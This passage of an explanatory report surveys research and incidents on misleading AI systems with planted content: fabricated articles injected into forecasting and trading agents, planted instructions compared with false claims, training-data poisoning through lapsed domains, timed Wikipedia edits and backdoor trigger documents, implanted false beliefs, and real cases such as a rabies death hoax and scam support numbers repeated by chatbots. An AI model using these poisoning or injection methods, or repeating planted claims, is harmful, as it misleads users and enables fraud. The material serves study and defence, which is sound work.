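An attacker might want to make a forecast useless rather than push it in a particular direction. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by giving the model two fabricated articles with opposite implications. They expected the model to become less certain and predict little movement.

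In clean runs, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on. That share fell to 30% with one fabricated article and 31% with two opposing articles. The opposing articles typically produced a forecast almost twice as large as the clean one, rather than cancelling out. However, the attacker lost control over the forecast's direction. Forecasts followed the original fabricated article 86% of the time when it was alone and 44% when the opposing article was present.

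In one case, a model had predicted a 0.6% rise for the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The team then gave it two articles, one about an invented supply deal with Apple and one about an invented antitrust lawsuit. The model predicted a 4.0% rise when the deal was listed first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit was listed first. This example is extreme, since being listed first made a difference of only about 9 percentage points on average.

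The models' written explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 that the team examined expressed uncertainty about the direction. This may be partly because the models had to give a single number for the return and could not report a range. An analyst who thought a share could rise 4% or fall 6% would also struggle to convey that in one number, although the models could have chosen a number nearer zero.

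### Why average accuracy hid the harm

Zhang and Stadie next compared the stock forecasts with how the stocks moved. They measured accuracy as the proportion of forecasts in which the direction was correct.

| Attacker's direction | Questions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the article in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50.4% | 14.9% |
| Turned out right | 96 | 45.6% | 86.0% |
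| All questions | 183 | 47.9% | 52.2% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the attack had done nothing, or had even helped slightly. The average works out as

(87 × 14.9% + 96 × 86.0%) ÷ 183 = 52.2%.

The first two rows reflect the same behaviour. The forecaster took the attacker's side about 85% of the time, whether or not that side was right. If it follows the attacker in a share f of cases, and the attacker is right in a share r, then

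accuracy = f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r).

When r is one half, accuracy is one half for any value of f. An attacker who guesses can therefore take over the forecaster completely and leave its accuracy at 50%. But the attacker can then choose the direction of each day's forecast, and so the direction of any trade a user bases on it.

The harm stayed hidden partly because the forecaster was right only 48% of the time without the attack, no better than a coin toss. If it had normally been right 70% of the time, the same attack would have pulled its accuracy down towards 50%, and the operator might have noticed. Accuracy therefore fails as a measure of harm when the forecaster has little skill to lose and the attacker has no inside knowledge, but Zhang and Stadie's conclusion that it is no longer useful is too broad. The size of the errors was a small clue, as it grew by 0.27 percentage points on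 average.

In Lu and Zhang's experiment, five articles pushing towards yes worsened the plain forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451. Pushing towards no improved the score to 0.217, because 85% of the questions resolved no, so an operator watching only the average would have thought the system was getting better.

### Is it the falsehood or the strong claim?

To test whether any new document would have changed the forecast, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine recent article in the same position on a separate set of control questions. It changed the decision in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for a fabricated article, and in 17% of market forecasts, compared with 52%. They attribute about a third of the effect to having a new document and the rest to the fabrication.

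The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of falsity. The fabricated articles were written to support a particular answer to a specific question, and most of the fabricated stock articles reported something dramatic, while the genuine articles were whatever the news happened to contain. A real $2.5 billion fine would presumably also have moved the Disney forecast, as it should.

Other results suggest that most of the effect comes from a strong, relevant claim. Zhang and Stadie also tested distorted articles, made by changing one fact in a genuine report. These reversed only 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for invented articles in the same system. Lu and Zhang's neutral articles were also machine-written, but five of them raised the plain forecaster's average probability by only 0.036, compared with 0.215 for five that argued for yes. The same forecaster also made bad mistakes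 on clean runs when genuine coverage suggested the wrong outcome, such as a report that Ukraine's president had sent Donald Trump a letter of apology.

A better control would match each fabricated article with a genuine one that made an equally strong claim about the same kind of event. If both moved the forecast equally, falsity would have no effect on the model, and lying would only let the attacker produce strong evidence whenever it was useful. That result seems most likely. When Zhang and Stadie asked the models to judge single passages, the models labeled 98% of the fabricated ones as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

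### What a frozen archive leaves out

Both teams added fabricated articles to saved collections of old news. This kept the false stories off the web and prevented the systems from looking up the outcome, but it also removed several obstacles a real attacker would face.

A fabricated article has to get into the archive before a system can retrieve it. Lu and Zhang note that a real attack would face delays and that the article might never be crawled. Some of Guerra and colleagues' pages, described earlier, never surfaced on the live web. The two rebuilt systems also lacked their owners' web search and ranking, and each searched an archive of only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. Zhang and Stadie measured exposure of about 90% with those designs on a small archive, so the figure doesn't show how often the commercial products would find a planted page.

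Genuine reports can keep a fabricated article from being retrieved. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the single-search forecaster retrieved the fabricated article in only 5% of runs because the archive held many real price reports. When the team inserted the article directly into the context, it still reversed 88% of opposing forecasts.

The experiments also used a frozen archive, so it contained no responses to the fabricated article. If a real website reported a $2.5 billion fine, Disney could deny it and journalists could call the regulator. A forecaster that ran an hour later might find those denials. How much this protects a system depends on how quickly it acts.

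### From forecasts to trades

A trading agent turns its view of the news into an order to buy, sell or hold. Researchers were attacking automated traders in experiments before these agents existed. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), researchers took control of a trading bot by making tiny changes to its market data, much as attacks on image classifiers alter pixels. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an attack that used text instead. Researchers misled stock-prediction models by quoting an influencer's tweet with a word or two changed.

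*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes attacks on a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of news headlines. The attacks altered headlines in ways that human readers couldn't see. Some changes stopped the system from linking a headline to the right company, and others added hidden words that reversed the headline's tone. In a 14-month simulation, altering headlines on a single day reduced total returns by an average of about 3.5% in relative terms. The largest loss was 17.7 percentage points of annual return. The system still made a profit, so its owner might not have noticed. Unlike a plainly written fabricated article, these attacks depended on a difference between what people and machines see on a page.

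#### Retrieved more often than acted on

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that distorted genuine Bitcoin news with small changes and learned from a trading agent's reactions which kinds of change worked. Over 60 trading days in March and April 2023, planted items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but its decision changed on only 16 days. With a rival method, planted items made up 73% of what the agent retrieved and changed its decision on 9 days.

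The 69% is the share of retrieved items that were planted, not exposure as used above, which is the share of runs that retrieved any planted item. Besides publishing content, the attack altered the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which an outsider with a website couldn't do. Without the altered instructions, the agent changed its decision on 14 days.

Profit was a poor measure of the damage here too. The clean agent gained 23.5% over the period and the attacked agent gained 22.3%. Under the three rival attacks, the agent gained more than the clean agent, between 40% and 53%, because Bitcoin's price happened to move in favor of the changed decisions.

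#### False news compared with planted instructions

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared false claims with planted instructions on the same agent, which used GPT-4o-mini to trade 15 US stocks. Each attack added a short text to the agent's news and counted as a success if it changed the action or the number of shares at all. False claims succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs, and planted instructions in 14% of 3,000. In 150 repeated runs with no injected text, the decision never changed.

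The gap is large, although two kinds of attack complicate the comparison. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to misuse tools that the agent didn't have, and excluding it raises the rate for instructions to 16%. One of the five kinds of false information also told the agent which indicators to consider, so it was partly an instruction. Without it, the rate for false information is 64%. The study therefore supports the earlier point about Germain's page, that a system can ignore instructions in the text it reads and still accept false claims there.

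Two short reports of scandals among a company's leaders changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run. Presentation also mattered. In a test with one stock and five runs, removing signs of credibility from one of these reports, without changing its claim, cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. The test was too small to put much weight on the exact figures.

In the main experiment, the researchers labelled the injected text as adversarial, which should have made it easier to reject. When they later mixed strong false reports into the news without a label, the reports changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from three companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ignored every labelled report but changed 46% of its decisions when the labels were removed. In tests of five strong labelled attacks, GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, changed its decision 45% of the time,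 about the same as the older GPT-4o (44%).

The simulated losses were much less dramatic. The attacker controlled the agent's trades, but whether they made money depended on market prices. Wang and Saxena gave the agent $10,000, let it borrow another $10,000, and replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. A single false item left the agent slightly better off on average, by $30 when the item encouraged buying and by $125 when it encouraged selling. Repeated false good news added an average of $1,309, mostly because one stock rose sharply, and repeated false bad news cost $309.

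A single attacked account would barely affect a large company's share price. Wang and Saxena see a greater danger, that thousands of similar agents could read the same false report and trade in the same direction at once. Their simulation didn't test this, because it replayed past prices, which the agent's orders couldn't change.

### Hoaxes in real markets

False news has moved market prices without the use of language models. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes.

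Zhang and Stadie cite two more cases. In May 2015, someone filed a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Avon's shares rose 20%. In September 2021, a false press release announced that Walmart would work with the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose about 30% before Walmart denied it. They also cite *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), which found that fraudulent financial news affected both prices and trading by small investors.

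These cases can't show how often such hoaxes work, because failed hoaxes rarely become famous. All three hoaxers also used a trusted channel: a news agency's account, a regulator's filing system and a press-release service. The forecasting experiments suggest that an attacker may not need a trusted name, since Lu and Zhang's articles worked as well under obscure names. In both studies, however, the researchers put the articles into the archive themselves.

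## What happens when false content enters training data?

A model trained on a false article may repeat its claim even if no search retrieves the article. An attack on a retrieval-augmented system, by contrast, works only if a search finds the article when somebody asks a question.

### From web page to model

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, where programs called crawlers follow links and save the pages they find. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many start from Common Crawl, a public collection of regular web snapshots. Developers then filter the text, typically removing duplicates, spam and pages that look badly written. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make the real next token more likely. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant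 that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that web-scale datasets are too large for people to check every item, and they cite a study that found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering. A fabricated article in clean newspaper prose is harder for a quality filter to catch. Unlike Siciliano and colleagues' attack on a fake-news detector, this attack doesn't need false labels, because a language model learns from unlabeled text.

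Planting false content in training data is much slower and less certain than planting a page for a search engine to find. Germain's hot-dog page reached ChatGPT's answers within 24 hours. If he had targeted training data, he would have had to wait for a developer to collect the page, train a model and release it, which usually takes months. In the meantime, he couldn't have found out whether the page had passed the filter or whether one page was enough to affect the model.

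Once a model has learned a false claim, deleting the original page doesn't remove the claim, which stays until somebody retrains the model. When the model answers from memory, it also doesn't provide a link that might make a reader suspicious. The delay between publishing a claim and a model learning it makes training data a poor target for someone who wants to move a share price the same day. The delay matters less for a claim that stays relevant for years, such as one about a vaccine's side effects.

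### Getting the text into a dataset

Hundreds of papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, but most assumed that the attacker could get it into the training set. Carlini's team asked how an outsider with little money might do that, and found two weaknesses in how people assemble datasets.

One attack targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with their captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By then an address may lead to something else, because domain names expire and anyone can then buy them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

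To find out whether people still downloaded such old lists, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of cases. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

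The second weakness affects text, so it is closer to fake news. Many language datasets include Wikipedia, which developers download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a page before the correction, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Because snapshots follow a predictable schedule, the team estimated that an attacker could time edits to get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of 35 other languages, reaching 25.3% for one of them. The team based these figures on past editing records and did not edit any articles. Bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

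#### What the remedies cover

For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, the team proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. A download program can then reject any file whose code doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this, but the check can also reject harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though many had probably just been resized or compressed.

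The team proposed that Wikipedia either save articles in random order or hold each snapshot and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Both remedies protect material that was sound when first checked, but neither would stop a fabricated article that an attacker posts on an ordinary website, because the file never changes and no moderator will correct it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that general web crawls have no trusted original version to compare against. They suggest that developers might accept only content that appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. For news, that rule would also exclude a true story that only one newspaper had reported.

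### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to measure how much false content an attacker needed as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. To poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the percentage matters.

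The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. These documents taught the model a hidden malfunction, called a backdoor, that made it produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

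The attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were still vulnerable even though they were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

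The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Another poisoned the data for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The 250 poisoned documents in this experiment trained the model to respond to a rare trigger phrase and contained no claims about the world, so the result doesn't show that 250 fake news stories can make a model treat a false claim as true. Almost nothing else in the training data teaches the model how to respond to the trigger phrase. A false claim about a vaccine, however, competes with all the accurate text about that vaccine, and a larger dataset will usually contain more of that text. The number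 of documents needed to make a model accept the claim could therefore grow with the dataset, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Their largest model is also small by 2026 standards.

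### Medical misinformation in the Pile

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false claims in training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of the study on the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet site, describes a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, which includes medical sources such as PubMed. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, one false claim, from a fabricated study, was that surgeons could safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

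Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers used a language model to write 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This required about 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The increase is modest, but it could still matter in a system that advises many patients. Its importance also depends on how often the model gave harmful answers when trained on clean data.

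Ordinary testing did not reveal the damage. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, probably because a benchmark that covers all of medicine has few questions about any one poisoned topic. TechSpot also reports that neither rewording the prompts nor instruction tuning, a common part of post-training, repaired the poisoned models. This is some evidence that false medical claims can survive the later stages of training that Souly and colleagues left out.

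The team's proposed defence checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. An algorithm picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed relationship in a graph that experts have validated. In a simulation, the defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and NYU Langone says it works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

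The 91.9% is the check's sensitivity, which doesn't measure how many correct answers the check would also flag. The check might flag a true new finding until somebody added it to the graph. The approach suits medicine because many medical facts are stable and experts have already catalogued them, whereas nobody has a validated graph of same-day news such as mergers.

### Which false beliefs hold under questioning?

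AI safety researchers also deliberately train models on false claims, for example to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with harmless errors. Their usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues described on Anthropic's alignment blog in April 2025. A language model writes thousands of documents, including news articles and textbook passages, as if the false claim were true, and the researchers train the target model on them.

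Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such claims take hold. They looked at whether a model applied the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The claims fell into four groups:

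- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Plausible but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Technical errors that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

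The model continued to treat most of the plausible claims as true when challenged. Its answers changed only slightly when the team told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. When asked to find the error in a passage containing the claim, it usually failed. A second model then argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions, and the trained model often defended the claim by citing details from the synthetic documents.

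Training instilled the obvious errors less firmly. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across all 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer was a good predictor of how well the training would work.

The results for recent events need some caution because the untrained model already favoured many of the false versions, which left little for training to change. It favoured them because the researchers had picked surprising real events, and the false version was often that nothing had happened.

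Models also applied planted claims in tasks that didn't mention them. One model, trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. Its reasoning sometimes included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the team searched for a pattern of internal activity that would separate planted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that worked for most claims but missed all the recent events and three of the five earlier ones.

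It is less clear how far a planted claim spreads to related beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a small test in which a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs as expected, but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model left the unrelated beliefs mostly alone, but didn't always change the related ones.

#### Training compared with prompting

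Models gave up false claims much more easily when the claims came from the prompt rather than from training. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model prompts written to be as convincing as possible. It used the claims in its work but often abandoned them during the debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by training a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but under repeated challenge the model still abandoned the claims more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents per claim did.

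A planted article in a search assistant's context is also text in a prompt, so a user may have a better chance of arguing the assistant out of the article's false claim than if the model had learned that claim in training. The comparison is loose because these prompts presented the claims as background facts, not as search results.

#### From the laboratory to the open web

In Slocum's experiments, models usually began to accept a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, with implausible claims needing more. A campaign that publishes in bulk, such as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites, could produce that many. Models learned the claim equally well whether the documents named famous institutions, fictional ones or none. Agreement among the documents had a much larger effect.

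But Slocum and colleagues had advantages that an outside attacker lacks. They chose the training data, and in their main experiments half of the documents supported the false claim and half were ordinary web pages. They trained a model that had already been through post-training, so the claim didn't have to survive that stage. They also didn't have to get past a developer's filter. An attacker's articles would be a tiny share of a web crawl, which might also include corrections and accurate reports on the same subject.

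When claims in the training data conflict, which one a model adopts probably depends on how often each appears. Slocum and colleagues cite work by Kang and Choi (2023) suggesting that models favour the more frequent claim. They also cite work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) which suggests that models favour sources that look trustworthy, but their own tests found little sign of this. If frequency determines the outcome, a false claim is most likely to prevail on a subject that few other people have written about. Planted pages also did best on such subjects in live search.

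## Is planted content already misleading AI products?

Yes, planted content has misled AI products in individual cases. During 2026, AI search products reported the death of a president who was alive, gave out scammers' phone numbers as airline helplines and linked to counterfeit shops. In most of these cases, somebody saved one false answer, but nobody repeated the question often enough to measure how frequently the false answer appeared. Researchers have measured rates for Russian propaganda. One test found that chatbots repeated false claims in about 33% of answers, and another found 5%.

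### The rabies story

Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai post invented news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. The forum opened in January 2026 and has 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. One of its stories was that US regulators had legally classified vanilla soy lattes as three bean soup.

In June 2026 members falsely announced that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, followed two days later by Donald Trump, whom Vance had bitten. A post quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) gives Vance's age as 205 and claims that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had recommended the bite, citing an article he wrote in red crayon when he was 14. Other members posted fake condolences and forged screenshots. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* ("Vance bit Trump and infected him with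 rabies"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the story then appeared on a website made to look like a local news outlet.

DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, then told users that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Brave's AI search repeated the claim that Vance had died. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that DuckDuckGo's answer cited an article from the fake outlet WKNA49 alongside an unrelated ABC News report.

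The false story of Trump's death probably reached DuckDuckGo's Search Assist through a live search rather than through training data. Search Assist cited a web page, gave the answer within three weeks of the supposed death, and had stopped giving it by 27 June, whereas training is far slower to pick up or drop a claim. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless blames poisoned training data. The security writer Bruce Schneier used the same label for the BBC's hot-dog experiment (Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*).

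It is less clear what users had to ask to get this answer. The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies* describes a screenshot in which the question was "When did Trump die of rabies?" That question assumes he died, and a search for it will mostly find pages by people who made the story up. Trump gets more news coverage than almost anyone, but before June probably almost nothing had been written about him and rabies. Even a question about a famous person can fall into a data void if it is narrow enough. AdNews, however, reports that the answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be a worse failure, because the web is full of evidence that he is alive.

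None of these accounts reports how many people saw the answer, or any harm beyond embarrassment to the companies. They also include little evidence of how often such pranks work. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning attacks are "pretty effective", but the article describes only one success. The Western Journal mentions another of the forum's stories, that New York's mayor had become president, but gives no example of a product repeating it.

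DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist and promised updates. Brave's spokesperson replied that no search engine is an oracle of truth, with or without AI, and that users should check the sources. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the posts are clearly satire. That's fair for people who visit the forum, where they can see dozens of equally silly posts around this one, but someone who reads a one-line answer in a search engine doesn't see those other posts.

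### Phone numbers that lead to scammers

In September 2026, researchers at Vigilance Security, an Israeli security company, described a more harmful campaign that they call Dark Sourcery. Scammers publish pages, PDF files and reviews that list their own phone number as the support line of a well-known company. They place many copies on forums, social networks and university or government websites. When somebody asks a chatbot how to reach an airline, it may retrieve one of these pages and give the scammers' number.

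The caller then reaches what sounds like a professional call centre. It offers to help with ordinary tasks such as cancelling a flight but charges far more than the airline would, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*. The researchers rang some of the numbers themselves. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a Serbian report on the campaign, describes people who offered help with a booking or a bank account. The conversation could then turn to the caller's card details.

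The researchers found scammers targeting 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, but chatbots did not necessarily give out false phone numbers for all of them. ilSoftware's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out that the figure comes from the company itself, not an independent census. A security company has a commercial interest in a high figure, although that doesn't make the figure wrong. Kurir adds that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts, login links or software updates, and that nobody knows how many people the scammers have deceived.

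OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This variation makes a single screenshot hard to check, but the problem could still affect many people. If a chatbot gave the scammers' number in 2% of answers, an engineer who asked ten times would have about an 82% chance of never seeing it, while about 2,000 of every 100,000 customers who asked would get the wrong number. To find out how common the problem is, somebody would have to ask the same questions hundreds of times and publish the rate, which the press accounts of Dark Sourcery don't give.

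#### Independent evidence

A journalist with no security product to sell provided better confirmation that these numbers reach users. Michelle Couch-Friedman, the ombudsman columnist at the travel site The Points Guy, found fake support numbers in Google's ordinary search results and in two of its AI features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* summarises her investigation, which she published on 27 October 2026.

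In one test, AI Mode recommended a "Primary US escalation line" for passengers of Swiss International Air Lines. The number belonged to scammers, and the source was a fertility clinic's hacked website. Other false numbers came from pages on University of California, Merced and US federal government websites. Rutgers University found and removed fraudulent files from its site after Couch-Friedman contacted it.

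The hacked sites matter because pages on an established domain did best in Guerra and colleagues' live experiment. A scammer who breaks into a university's website may benefit from its reputation without spending years building one. A rule such as "trust .edu and .gov addresses" would also have approved several of the hacked pages.

Couch-Friedman also found a traveller, Marcia Hannon, who had called one of the numbers. Swiss had changed a connection for Hannon and five companions, and the number printed on their tickets was disconnected. After more than an hour in the airline's online chat queue, she searched Google for a number and reached a man who offered to change the flights and refund the tickets. He sent her a card authorisation form with the airline's logo, which she signed. American Express soon alerted her to a $4,500 charge from an unrelated online marketplace, which it had flagged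 before processing.

This is the best-documented case of a person acting on a planted number, but Travel Noire doesn't specify whether Hannon got it from an AI answer or an ordinary link. That matters for judging what AI has added to the problem. In its report on the security company Aurascape's earlier findings about scam numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, Gizmodo notes that con artists had planted fake numbers in Google's search results for years. An AI answer probably makes the fraud easier, because the user sees one number and can call it without opening the page it came from. Nobody has compared how often people call numbers from the two kinds of result.

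### Counterfeit shops

Scammers have also got fake copies of real online shops into ChatGPT's shopping results. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found links to cloned websites of two British retailers, the furnishings chain Dunelm and the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders and payment details, and delivered nothing.

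Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, no longer ran a separate website for the brand. Customers were still looking for one, and the clones had no official site to compete with. This is another data void, created by a commercial event rather than by the scammers.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. A ChatGPT spokesperson said the sites had been removed from its search index, which suggests that ChatGPT found them through live search instead. The scammers may not have been targeting chatbots, since a cloned shop with a plausible address also works on people who use an ordinary search engine. TechSpot's article doesn't give the number of shoppers who reached the clones through ChatGPT.

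### The dispute over the Pravda network

The people behind political campaigns are more patient than scammers and may want to influence many answers at once. The largest known example is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted more than 3.6 million stories from it in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Vinci, a former CIA officer, writes in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that the network aims to get models to pass propaganda on to trusting users. His evidence for this comes from NewsGuard, as does the account in Ynet's *From Russia to Iran*, so neither article is independent confirmation.

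In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on fifteen false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and in the role of a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers, corrected it in 48% and gave no information in 18%. In 56 answers they linked directly to the network's stories.

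Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different result later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. "Grooming" means flooding the web with material so that language models absorb it. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. They attributed most of the repetition to topics with little reliable coverage, and concluded that the evidence for successful grooming was weak.

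#### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap could come from the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in a share a of answers about obscure stories and a share b of answers about well-covered ones. If obscure stories make up a share s of the test, then

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose, with invented values, that a is 40% and b is 2%. A test in which 80% of questions concern obscure stories would then give a rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 2% = 32.4%. If only 10% did, the rate would be 5.8%. The same chatbot could therefore produce both teams' results without either team making a mistake.

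NewsGuard based its questions on claims it knew the network had promoted. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't give a sample of what people ask. The combined rate also includes requests from a self-declared propagandist for a false story. A chatbot that writes one has failed to refuse a bad request, but it hasn't misled the user, who already wanted the falsehood. The neutral questions are the closest to ordinary use, so the combined rate is a poor estimate of what an ordinary reader would see.

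The two tests' results look much closer when measured by links. NewsGuard's 56 answers are 12% of 450, and Alyukov and colleagues found 8%. Although one test counts links to particular stories and the other counts references to sites, both measures depend less on how a researcher judges the wording of an answer.

A link is also better evidence of where a chatbot got a claim than the claim alone. The Pravda sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts, so a chatbot that repeats one of their stories without a link may have found it elsewhere. For the same reason, NewsGuard's audit can't show how much the network changed the answers. Measuring that would require rerunning the audit with the network's sites removed from the search index. Only the companies that run the chatbots can easily do this, and it still wouldn't remove anything a model had learned in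 training.

The study by Alyukov and colleagues found a low rate on four chatbots at one time, which doesn't rule out that chatbots often repeat planted claims on questions outside the study. Data voids don't rule out manipulation either, because a network that publishes 10,000 stories a day in dozens of languages will fill many of them, whether or not anyone planned to fill each one. But the finding is evidence against the broader fear that volume alone can override good reporting on major subjects.

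#### Evidence of effort without evidence of effect

A more recent campaign is well documented, but whether it worked is unknown. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a supposed American think tank, which the Guardian had reported was part of an Israeli-funded attempt to make chatbots give pro-Israel arguments. The site published more than half a million words and a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a byline. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm that had received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government.

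That is good evidence of who paid for the content and why, but the column cites no test of whether any chatbot repeated it. The column also warns that whatever a chatbot reads permanently becomes part of its training data. That can happen, but a page retrieved for one answer may never enter a training set.

### What the companies do about it

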